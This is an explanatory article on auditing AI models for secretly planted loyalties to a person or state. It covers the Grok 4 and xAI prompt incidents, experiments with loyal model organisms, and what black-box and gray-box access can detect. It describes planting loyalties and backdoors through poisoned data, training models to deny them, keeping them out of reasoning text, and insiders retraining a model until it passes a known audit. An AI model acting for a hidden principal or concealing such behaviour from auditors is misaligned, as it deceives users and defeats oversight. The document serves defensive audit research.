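# What auditors are allowed to see when they search an AI model for hidden loyalties

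## What a hidden-loyalty audit is, and who controls the evidence

In an audit of an AI model, people from outside the company that built it examine the model for faults and report what they find. A hidden-loyalty audit checks whether somebody secretly built the model to serve a person, a company, a political party or a state. The worry has grown as more offices rely on such models, because anyone who biased a widely used model could slightly bias the work of everyone who relies on it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and describes defence contracts that now cover intelligence analysis and strategic planning.

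The auditor depends on the developer (the company that trains the model) for access to the model, the records of how it was made and the staff who can explain those records. But the developer, or someone who works there, may have planted the loyalty.

### Secret loyalty, principal, activation condition

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model, without disclosing it, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls that actor the principal and gives an adversary state and an executive at an AI company as examples. The activation condition is the set of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour.

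A secret loyalty is both deliberate and concealed. A model that accidentally learns to favour a politician from its training text has a bias but no secret loyalty. A model has an overt loyalty if its published specification (the document in which a developer sets out intended behaviour) tells it to favour its maker. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties.

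Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, needed a version they could measure. They describe a narrow secret loyalty as a shift in probabilities. Let $A$ be the principal, $c$ the activation condition, and $F_A$ the set of outputs that favour $A$. Then for an input $x$, in symbols,

$$P_{\text{trained}}(F_A \mid x) > P_{\text{base}}(F_A \mid x) \quad \text{if } c \text{ holds in } x,$$

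and the two probabilities are about equal otherwise. They also require that someone installs the loyalty before release, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm when it activates. In their experiment $A$ was a politician and $c$ was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician. The model then encouraged the user to act, and auditors who could only converse with it could hardly tell it from an untouched model unless they already knew the principal.

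That definition poses a problem for anyone auditing a commercial product, because it compares the model with a baseline, a version from before the tampering. Lamerton and Roger had the baseline because they started from Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. For a closed model, only the developer has it.

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first is activation breadth. At the narrow end, a trigger defined by the attacker, such as a password, activates the loyalty. At the wide end, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises it, the model continuously assesses whether the context calls for action. The second is the breadth of the action space, which ranges from one action the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model judges would help the principal.

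A model that inserts one known flaw into computer code whenever it meets a certain string has a narrow trigger and a narrow range of actions, and security researchers would call it a backdoor. A model that behaves like a human spy is wide in both respects, and Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for this kind. Lamerton and Roger's models fall in between, since no fixed phrase sets them off but they do roughly one sort of thing. An auditor will find it very hard to discover a narrow trigger by chance. A wide trigger gives the auditor many more chances to see the model act on its loyalty, but each act may pass for an ordinary judgment call.

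### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

A public case from July 2025 shows what outsiders can and can't find out. Elon Musk's company xAI released a model called Grok 4, and within days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The computer scientist Simon Willison bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked the model to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning text on his screen showed that it searched Musk's posts on X before answering "Israel".

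The behaviour varied. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model ran several general searches and produced a long comparison. He also got the model to print its standing instructions, which called for sources from all sides and did not mention Musk. His best guess was that the model had inferred a stance from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody intended this.

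xAI's own account came out much the same. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company first wrote that such deference was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and on 15 July it listed the behaviour among the issues it had found and changed the instructions.

This was undisclosed deference to an identifiable person in a widely used model, and Kwon and colleagues cite it as such. Whether it was a secret loyalty depends on intent. The visible searches suggest an accident, since a competent saboteur is unlikely to have left them in view. But outsiders had only the model's answers, reasoning text and instructions, not the examples xAI had trained it on. The Decoder also noted that xAI had not published system cards, the technical documents in which other developers describe training and testing.

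### How a model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

Developers build a language model in stages, and someone could plant a loyalty at any of them.

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment (token) across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. This produces the weights, a file of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer is left with the text collection, the code that filtered it and the logs of the run. This is also the stage that outsiders can reach, because they can publish text that the developer may collect. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, which let users get past its safety guardrails. They also cite an Anthropic finding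 that 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But outsiders cannot control which documents survive the filters, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether such a blunt method could install a sophisticated loyalty.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. The developer feeds it example conversations and then rewards good answers, often in simulated tasks called environments. The evidence from this stage is the examples, the reward signals and the environments. Most of this material is private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access, although outsiders can, for example, manipulate thumbs-up ratings if the developer trains on them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than the pretraining text because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

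Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, and records how well each one predicts text it was not trained on. Adding random noise to the weights causes a visible jump in that record. A subtler attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with the poisoned ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums, short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it, to guard against such swaps.

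The last two stages involve no training. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. An employee can change it in minutes, and the change leaves behind the new text and, if the company keeps one, an edit history. The production service, which ordinary customers use, combines the model with its system prompt, search tools, and input and output filters. It produces usage logs, which the developer keeps, and answers, which anyone can collect.

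The production service may also differ from the models the developer uses internally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, points out that companies use models internally for months before release, and that employees can get versions with few of the public safeguards. A clean audit of the production service does not show that these internal models are free of hidden loyalties.

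### Four levels of access

The developer decides how much of this evidence an auditor sees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the levels of access an auditor can have. Most of the later literature builds on that classification, and the four levels below follow it with small changes.

- With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. The auditor sees nothing else, neither the model's internal workings nor the records of its training.
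- Gray-box access adds some internal information or control, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token, its full reasoning text, or limited fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples). There are many shades of it, so the label means little until the auditor lists what the developer actually provided.
- With white-box access, the auditor can read and run the weights, retrain copies of the model, and inspect its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input) and gradients (how a result would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). The auditor can then calculate which inputs push the model towards a behaviour, where a black-box tester has to guess.
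- With training-data access, the auditor can search the text, examples, reward signals and environments that went into the model. A planted example is there to find even if the loyalty never activates during a test.

The levels of access are not strictly nested, since an auditor can have all of a model's weights without its training data, or the data without the weights. Casper and colleagues treat training data as one part of a larger category, "outside-the-box" access, which also includes source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of the developer's internal evaluations. Internal findings could matter a great deal in a loyalty case. If an employee once flagged that the model was oddly kind to one senator, the auditor would want to know that and what the company did about it.

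Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This addresses the developer's reasonable fear of theft, but every result the auditor studies comes from the developer's machines.

Casper and colleagues argue that, without legal requirements, companies have strong incentives to limit what auditors get. They note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. When they wrote, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had been mostly black-box. Access has widened somewhat since then. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which the evaluation organisation METR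 describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, that assessment concerned agents that escape human control, not agents that serve a hidden principal.

### Three suspects

How much the developer's help is worth depends on who planted the loyalty.

Suppose first that an outsider planted the loyalty, such as a foreign intelligence service that poisoned public text or broke into the company's network. The developer is a victim in this case, so an auditor can mostly assume that its cooperation is sincere. Its records may still be incomplete or wrong, because the company does not know what happened and a capable intruder may have edited the logs. A company that has already sold the model to banks and ministries might also prefer to fix the problem quietly rather than have the audit's findings published.

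An insider who acts against the organisation is harder to deal with. The company as a whole wants the truth, but individual employees handle the auditor's requests, and one of them may be the culprit. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior engineers work directly with training pipelines, data and weights, and draw less attention than executives.

xAI has twice given an explanation of this kind, both times about system prompts. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and video games. xAI put this down to an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, and said that its code review process had been circumvented,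 according to Newsday (2025). Both explanations may well be true. But both came from the company, and outsiders had no means of checking who made the change or on whose wishes. The February case is in one way closer to a secret loyalty than Grok 4 was, since somebody did write that instruction on purpose.

The remaining suspect is the developer's own leadership. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest fit because it cheated on the emissions tests that were supposed to catch it. If the leadership is the culprit, the auditor learns nothing from its cooperation, because the same people decide which model the auditor receives, which records exist and which employees are free to talk.

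Researchers disagree about which suspects to worry about most. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, with a special warning about executives. Forethought's report on coups ranks the leaders of AI projects first. The rankings differ partly because Forethought is considering a period when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, so a chief executive could order a loyalty built into the next model without any other human knowing. As of April 2025, Forethought thought that inserting one into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it still took so much technical work. The groups of suspects also overlap, since states recruit employees.

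At the start of an audit, the auditor does not know which of these cases applies, and a model that favours somebody looks much the same in all of them. That leaves two separate questions. The first is what an auditor could find if the developer hands over exactly what it claims to. The second is what evidence, apart from the developer's word, shows that it did.

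## Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor can query the same model the developer sells but gets nothing else. If the model urges users to sabotage one senator's rivals but doesn't do this for any other senator, the transcripts are good evidence of a loyalty, and the auditor can collect them without further help from the developer. The auditor can't tell from the transcripts who planted the loyalty or whether anyone intended it. Outsiders ran into this limit with Grok 4. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, that result applies only to the kinds of conversation the auditor tried.

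Lamerton and Roger measured how much that last restriction matters. They built model organisms, which are models given a known flaw on purpose to see which methods detect it. The flaw in this case was a hidden loyalty, and they audited the models with varying amounts of inside knowledge.

### How the loyal models behave

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on about 60,000 invented conversations. Some showed the model encouraging extreme supporters of the chosen politician. Others showed it refusing users who backed the same politician without being extreme, or who were extreme supporters of a different one. The refusals taught it to keep the loyalty narrow. A training penalty also kept its answers to ordinary questions close to the original Qwen's.

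They tested the result on new conversations that Grok 4 wrote, because other models had written the training set. At each size, the loyalty activated in about 70% of the 200 conversations that met the condition. It activated in at most one in 40 conversations that did not, and in at most one in 100 where the user favoured the wrong politician.

A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained only on the encouraging conversations. It acted for other politicians in 19% of the conversations about them (hand checks suggest the true figure is nearer 13%), mostly for ones who resembled the real principal. It also activated in 39% of conversations where the user was an extreme opponent of the principal. A careless attacker therefore gets a loyalty that also activates in unintended cases. The audits still missed this model until the auditor knew the principal's name, although the unintended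 activations might have given a black-box auditor more chances to notice the loyalty.

### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

The auditor's knowledge changed from level to level, but the auditor's access stayed the same. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five static techniques, which used prompts written in advance. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. Another was to start the model's reply with words ending in "My loyalty is to" and let it continue. A variant put those words in what looked like the model's private notes. They also dropped the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty. In the fifth technique, they wrote one user message and let the model write both sides of the conversation from there.

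In an ordinary chat window, an auditor can only question the model directly. The other four techniques need an interface that gives the auditor control over the raw text, so some kinds of "black-box" access allow more techniques than others.

Each technique used ten prompts, each sampled three times, for a total of 150 completions per model at each level across all techniques. The table gives the share that revealed the loyalty.

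| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Surprisingly, an auditor at level 3, who knew exactly which circumstances triggered the model's behaviour but not whom it served, got no hits. At level 4, with the principal's name, the auditor got a few. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, because a hit had to include the principal, the condition and the behaviour, and the auditor's prompt at level 4 already supplied the principal. But the untrained Qwen models scored zero at all five levels, so leading questions alone don't explain the rise.

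The scoring was strict because a model often invents a hidden loyalty when an auditor presses it about them. An AI judge flagged 106 completions across all the models as revelations, and Lamerton and Roger kept 71 after reading them by hand. They could reject the other 35 because they knew what they had planted. A real auditor wouldn't know this and would have to investigate all 106.

They also ran Petri, an automated AI auditor from Anthropic. It takes a written brief, plays the user over many turns and scores the resulting transcripts for things like cooperation with misuse. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty never activated at levels 1 to 3, and the scores hardly separated trained from untrained models at levels 1 to 4.

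At level 5, where Petri's brief was to pose as a frustrated supporter of the politician, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the small, medium and large models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking text in 70% of its conversations, more than the loyal model of the same size. This is probably because the behaviour consists of helping an angry person do something terrible, and a small model with weak safeguards may do that for anybody.

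So a count of bad transcripts proves little without a comparison. Lamerton and Roger made one by repeating the audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. With the static techniques at level 5, the behaviour appeared in 18% of 50 completions for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also distinguished the real principal from the others on three of four measures. This method is useful to outside auditors, who usually lack an untampered baseline but can always swap one name for another. However, it worked only when the auditor already knew both the principal and the condition. At level 4, the Petri comparison showed no meaningful difference between the names.

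### Weak loyalties and better tools

Weak loyalties may explain some of these missed detections as much as weak audits do. The models acted on their loyalty in about 70% of conversations built like their training data, and noticeably less often in Petri's improvised ones. The gap grew when Lamerton and Roger diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones, down to 3.125% of the training set. Those models still acted on the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the matching conversations, but at level 5 Petri elicited the behaviour from only one of the three, in 3 of 20 conversations. An automated reading of the training data did find planted examples.

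A loyalty that seldom appears in unfamiliar settings is hard to find, but it also does less for its principal. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty appear as often in unfamiliar settings as in familiar ones. Such a model would be more dangerous, but an auditor who happened on the right scenario would also see more evidence of the loyalty.

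Auditors have done better on a larger model with better tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. They then had an AI investigator examine each model. The investigator knew that a behaviour had been planted and could make ten guesses at the end. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs using chat alone, and in 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to complete as raw text.

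Most of that gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared after the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from example conversations, so they are more comparable to the harder half of *AuditBench*. In a 2025 auditing game played by human teams, the one team limited to queries did not find the planted objective.

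Some *AuditBench* models show their hidden behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a comparison of 13 *AuditBench* models with an unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

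### What zero hits rule out

Say a model shows its loyalty with probability $p$ in any one conversation, and the auditor draws $n$ conversations independently at random. The chance of seeing nothing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ clean conversations, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly $3/n$. That is about 10% for 30 completions and 2% for 150. (Lamerton and Roger use a slightly different formula and get 11% and 2%.) If a single technique in their experiment found nothing, the model could still reveal its loyalty one time in ten. The real uncertainty is larger than these bounds suggest, because the 30 completions came from only ten different prompts.

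An auditor with a bigger budget can lower this bound much further. If 200,000 conversations show no sign of a hidden loyalty, the rate is probably below one in 67,000. A service that handles a million similar conversations a day could still have up to 15 in which the model acts on the loyalty.

More seriously, the bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the sample. Lamerton and Roger also trained an ordinary backdoor, in which the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples, whereas the narrow loyalty needed the full 60,000 or so. An auditor would have no reason to type the trigger sentence. If the trigger were instead a random string of eight lowercase letters, there would be about 209 billion candidates, and 200,000 guesses would cover about one in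 a million of them.

The model did, however, sometimes declare its love without the trigger, in 21% of cases early in training and still in 1% after 16,000 examples. At the 1% rate, 300 ordinary messages would have a 95% chance of producing at least one misfire, if misfires are spread evenly. A patient attacker could presumably lower the rate or choose a less conspicuous response.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does with customers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that models can sometimes detect an evaluation. An attacker can use this ability to hide a loyalty from auditors. The activation conditions in Lamerton and Roger's level 3 instructions to Petri include evidence that the scenario is real and that the user is not a researcher probing the model. A loyalty with that condition has a lower $p$ in the audit than in real use, and running more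 conversations of the same artificial kind won't correct for the difference.

### How many principals must an auditor test?

If random sampling won't do, the auditor can guess. Lamerton and Roger suggest taking a list of possible principals and a list of possible activation conditions, auditing every pairing, and looking for one that stands out. They budget about 20 Petri conversations for each pairing. With 100 principals and 100 conditions, that makes

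$$100 \times 100 \times 20 = 200{,}000$$

conversations, before any control runs. They call brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of hypotheses "computationally prohibitive" and would have auditors start with the likeliest threats.

Computing power may be the smaller obstacle, at least for a large company. If each of the 10,000 pairings has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by luck, the auditor should expect about 500 false alarms. Retesting in new conversations would rule out most of these, but it would still flag pairings where the model helps any extremist who asks, as the smallest Qwen did. The search would also miss the loyalty if the condition that triggers it isn't on the list.

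Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, is more hopeful in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026). He argues that there are few plausible principals: senior officials in adversary states, the United States and allied governments; the leaders of AI companies; and technical staff with access to training. He counts about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if all the insiders are included. He also expects that a secret loyalty would require fairly predictable kinds of misbehaviour, which auditors could test for in realistic scenarios.

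Cutting the list from 100 principals to 25 reduces the search above to 50,000 conversations, while expanding it to 2,000 raises the total to 4 million. The total depends just as much on the number of conditions, and Banerjee gives no comparable count of those, so his argument is strongest if the principal's name alone is enough to elicit the loyal behavior.

Lamerton and Roger's results give him some support. At level 4, where the auditor has the name but not the condition, the hit rate was 3% to 6%, or between five and nine hits in 150 completions, and the untrained models produced none. An auditor who sampled 150 completions for each of 25 names would need only 3,750 in total, and would have drawn hits from all three main models if the politician was on the list. But those hits would be hard to recognise, because at level 5 the wrong names drew out the behaviour 4% to 8% of the time, about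 as often as the right name did at level 4. The diluted models would mostly have gone undetected anyway, since two produced one hit each and the third produced none.

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares planted loyalties with goals that a model picks up by accident, and it makes a similar case for working through a list of names. One test it proposes is to tell the model "I am X", ask for something harmful, and see whether the model complies more readily for some names than for others. A model that takes orders from its principal must have some way to recognise that principal, and an auditor can try to imitate whatever signal it uses. The essay concedes that a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass tests this obvious. If the model recognises its principal by a password, the auditor still has to guess it.

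Banerjee adds that defenders need to catch each principal only once. After that they can dismiss or prosecute the attacker and retrain the model, though he grants that this works less well against states. This argument holds only if someone can trace the loyalty to whoever planted it. Transcripts can show that a model favours a politician, but a foreign intelligence service or an over-keen employee might have planted that loyalty without the politician knowing.

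The most optimistic statement comes from Tom Davidson in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, January 2026), a research note he describes as rough. He writes that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but that this could change as models get better at hiding secrets. He calls loyalties that wait for a password "very hard for audits to catch". Among the extra advantages that an experiment might give the defenders, he lists being allowed to test for a specific hidden goal, such as loyalty to President Macron. Banerjee thinks auditors can get that advantage simply by writing down the names.

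Much of the disagreement is about which kind of loyalty to expect. Davidson and Banerjee both worry a great deal about a model that constantly looks for chances to help its principal. Auditors would have so many occasions to catch such a model that a short list of names and some realistic scenarios might be enough. Lamerton and Roger tested a loyalty with one narrow condition, where detection is limited by the list of conditions auditors try. Their evidence doesn't refute the optimists, who have not run their own experiment on a broad loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats as an open question whether current methods can build a broad loyalty at all.

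They also differ on how much the attacker knows about the audit. An insider who has the auditor's list of names and prompts can keep retraining the model until it passes. Davidson suggests companies may need to restrict who knows the details of their audits. Outside auditors have a harder time keeping those details secret, because every prompt goes to the developer's machines, where someone can log it and use it to prepare for the next audit.

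## Gray-box access

A developer can grant any part of gray-box access without the rest, so two auditors who both truthfully report having gray-box access may have seen different things. One might have seen token probabilities but only a summary of the model's reasoning, while the other might have seen the full reasoning but no probabilities.

### Where authors draw the borders

Authors also disagree about which permissions count as gray-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies permissions one by one and counts a very wide range of them as black-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) grades techniques from dark gray to light gray. The table shows where six permissions fall.

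| Permission | Classification |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Gray-box for both Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues |
| Full reasoning text | Black-box for Charnock and colleagues |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer) | Black-box for Lamerton and Roger |
| System prompt | "Model information" for Charnock and colleagues, who treat it separately from access to the model |
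| A version without refusals, or with outer filters off | Black-box for Charnock and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples | Gray-box for Charnock and colleagues, light gray for Tlaie and Farrell, at least de facto white-box for Casper and colleagues |

So an auditor who reports "black-box access" may have had four of these six permissions or none of them.

### Token probabilities

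An auditor who can see the probability of each possible next token can measure behaviour too rare to turn up in a sample.

Suppose that in a certain conversation the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering with one particular sentence that favours a senator. An auditor who samples answers and wants a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

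samples. With token probabilities, the auditor can supply the sentence and ask how likely the model was to write it. If $x$ is the conversation and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the sentence, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the sentence has four tokens and the model gives each a one-in-ten probability after the ones before it, the probability of the whole sentence is their product, 1 in 10,000. The auditor gets that from one query, without the model having to write the sentence. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this shortcut in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to measure how likely Anthropic's models were to give out dangerous chemical and biological information.

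But the auditor must already know both the context and the wording. If the activation condition is missing from $x$, a loyal model gives the sentence about the same probability as an honest one, so the auditor learns nothing from the query. An auditor who doesn't know the condition still has to guess it, though each guess takes less work to test.

The wording matters because a model can express one loyalty in many ways. A model might urge sabotage in 70% of matching conversations but spread this over a million equally likely phrasings. Each phrasing would then have a probability below one in a million, so the model would look harmless to an auditor who checked the probability of only one sentence. An auditor who sampled a few answers would catch it almost at once. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a specific output may not reflect how likely the model is to produce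 the behaviour in some other form.

Token probabilities are probably more useful for comparisons. An auditor can compute the probability of the same sentence with each of 25 politicians' names in it and see whether one stands out. Sampling can't make this comparison when every version is rare because, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, a sample will almost always show zero cases whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. The auditor would still have to account for the fact that any model assigns higher probabilities to famous names than to obscure ones.

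Output probabilities can also help an auditor extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Jones and colleagues computed the probability of a bad output for each test query, then used the ten highest values to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and it has no trend to extrapolate if none of the test queries comes near the condition that activates the hidden loyalty.

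Developers may report token probabilities only for tokens the model generated, which prevents auditors from scoring sentences they wrote themselves. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes this obstacle with some closed models and works around it by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini yes-or-no questions, then comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. A loyalty auditor could do the same while swapping the names in the questions, but this measures what the model says about an action, which may differ from what it does.

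The interface may also list only the few most likely tokens. If the top five share 99.9% of the probability, the auditor learns that any other token has at most a 0.1% chance, but can't tell whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. This limit affected even the yes-or-no test, where "yes" or "no" was missing from GPT-4o-mini's list in five cases.

Ordinary customers have been losing access to token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 provide them for up to 20 tokens at each position, GPT-5 provides none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide them for up to five tokens in some configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided them for 20 tokens, but Google withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful, because Charnock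 and colleagues note that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Developers could still switch the feature on for an auditor.

### Reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model with a hidden loyalty has to judge whether the user is a genuine supporter of its principal or a researcher running a test, it may write that judgment in its reasoning even when its final answer doesn't reveal the loyalty. Users noticed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions because they could see its reasoning.

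A developer can replace the full text of the model's reasoning with a summary, which may drop the one sentence that names the politician. Training can also teach a model to leave things out of the full text. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it read the reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It found none, but called its evidence weak. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and did not independently verify this. In a loyalty audit, the person giving that assurance may be the insider who planted the loyalty. If that insider had trained the model to keep the principal's name out of its reasoning, they could give auditors the full text without exposing the loyalty.

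The developer may also limit what the auditor can publish. Lucas Sato wrote that METR's public report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of OpenAI's assurances, though he said the omissions did not affect the conclusions.

### Prefilling the answer

Prefilling can get a model past the point where it would normally refuse or deny, but it did little for Lamerton and Roger. Even when they knew the principal's name, prefilled answers exposed none of the three main models and the carelessly trained fourth model in only one of 30 completions. Prefilled private notes never worked with the name known. Asking directly did better, exposing each main model three to five times out of 30. These counts are too small to rank the techniques, but they give no reason to expect much from prefilling alone.

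Prefilling may be more useful when combined with token probabilities. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a single revealing keyword after the words that would lead up to it. This gave higher readings than scoring a whole sentence but required prefilling. An auditor looking for a loyalty could prefill "The politician I most want to help is" and read off the probability of each name on a list.

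A developer can bar auditors from writing the start of a model's response altogether, or let them write the start of the visible answer but not of the reasoning. In the second case, an auditor can control how the answer begins but can't steer the reasoning that comes before it.

### The system prompt

Somebody who wants a model to favour a politician may not need to train it, since an instruction in the system prompt might be enough. An auditor who has the prompt can look for such an instruction, and can run the same test with and without the prompt to see where a bias comes from. If the favouritism disappears when the auditor removes the prompt, the weights are probably not the source.

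System prompts change behaviour in ways that matter for an audit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, helped the model handle harmful requests better than the bare model that programmers can access. An auditor who tests only the bare model could miss a loyalty that exists in the consumer product, or see harmful behaviour that the product's instructions would suppress.

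Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt in the minimal level of disclosure. The fuller levels add non-public tool configurations and the software that assembles prompts and runs the model as an agent. If a developer shares only the prompt, the auditor would not see that a search tool secretly ranks one party's sources first. The developer may also use different prompts for different customers, so the auditor needs to ask for all of them, with dates.

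### Versions without refusals or filters

Developers often train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. They also run filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who can switch the filters off can tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. Casper and colleagues list the inability to study filters separately among the main weaknesses of black-box audits.

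This matters for loyalties like the one Lamerton and Roger built. A model that encourages violence on a politician's behalf might trigger an output filter every time, and the auditor would see only a standard error message. The filter itself could also be biased, if it blocks criticism of one senator but not of the others. To check for that, the auditor needs to see the filter's decisions, which Charnock and colleagues class as gray-box access. A developer can turn the filters off for the auditor and still keep those decisions private.

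The helpful-only version is harder to use. It can show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and Anthropic used one to test whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign. But a loyalty may consist of doing for one person what the model refuses to do for anybody else, and a version that helps everyone wouldn't show that difference. The helpful-only version has also been trained differently from the public one. If somebody planted the loyalty during safety training, a version without that training wouldn't contain it.

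### Fine-tuning through an interface

With fine-tuning access, the auditor uploads example conversations, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the auditor questions that copy without seeing its weights. The auditor might, for example, upload conversations in which a model answers honestly about itself, to weaken any training that taught the model to deny its loyalty. Fine-tuning has exposed hidden behaviour in contests where some teams planted it and others searched for it.

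Training a model on confessions may cause it to produce false ones, so the auditor should also train a model known to be clean on the same examples, if one is available, and compare the two. The extra training may also erase a weak loyalty before the auditor detects it.

When an auditor fine-tunes a model through an interface, the developer decides which examples to accept. An automatic check for harmful content might reject the conversations that would bring out a violent loyalty, so Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning. The developer can also cap the number of examples or fix the training objective. (Charnock and colleagues class the ability to choose the objective as white-box access.) The developer can see from the uploaded examples which loyalty the auditor suspects.

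### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

METR has given one of the clearest public accounts of an auditor's access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) lists interface access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning text. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR does not define "railfree", though the name suggests that OpenAI removed some safeguards. The list does not include token probabilities, fine-tuning or the system prompt.

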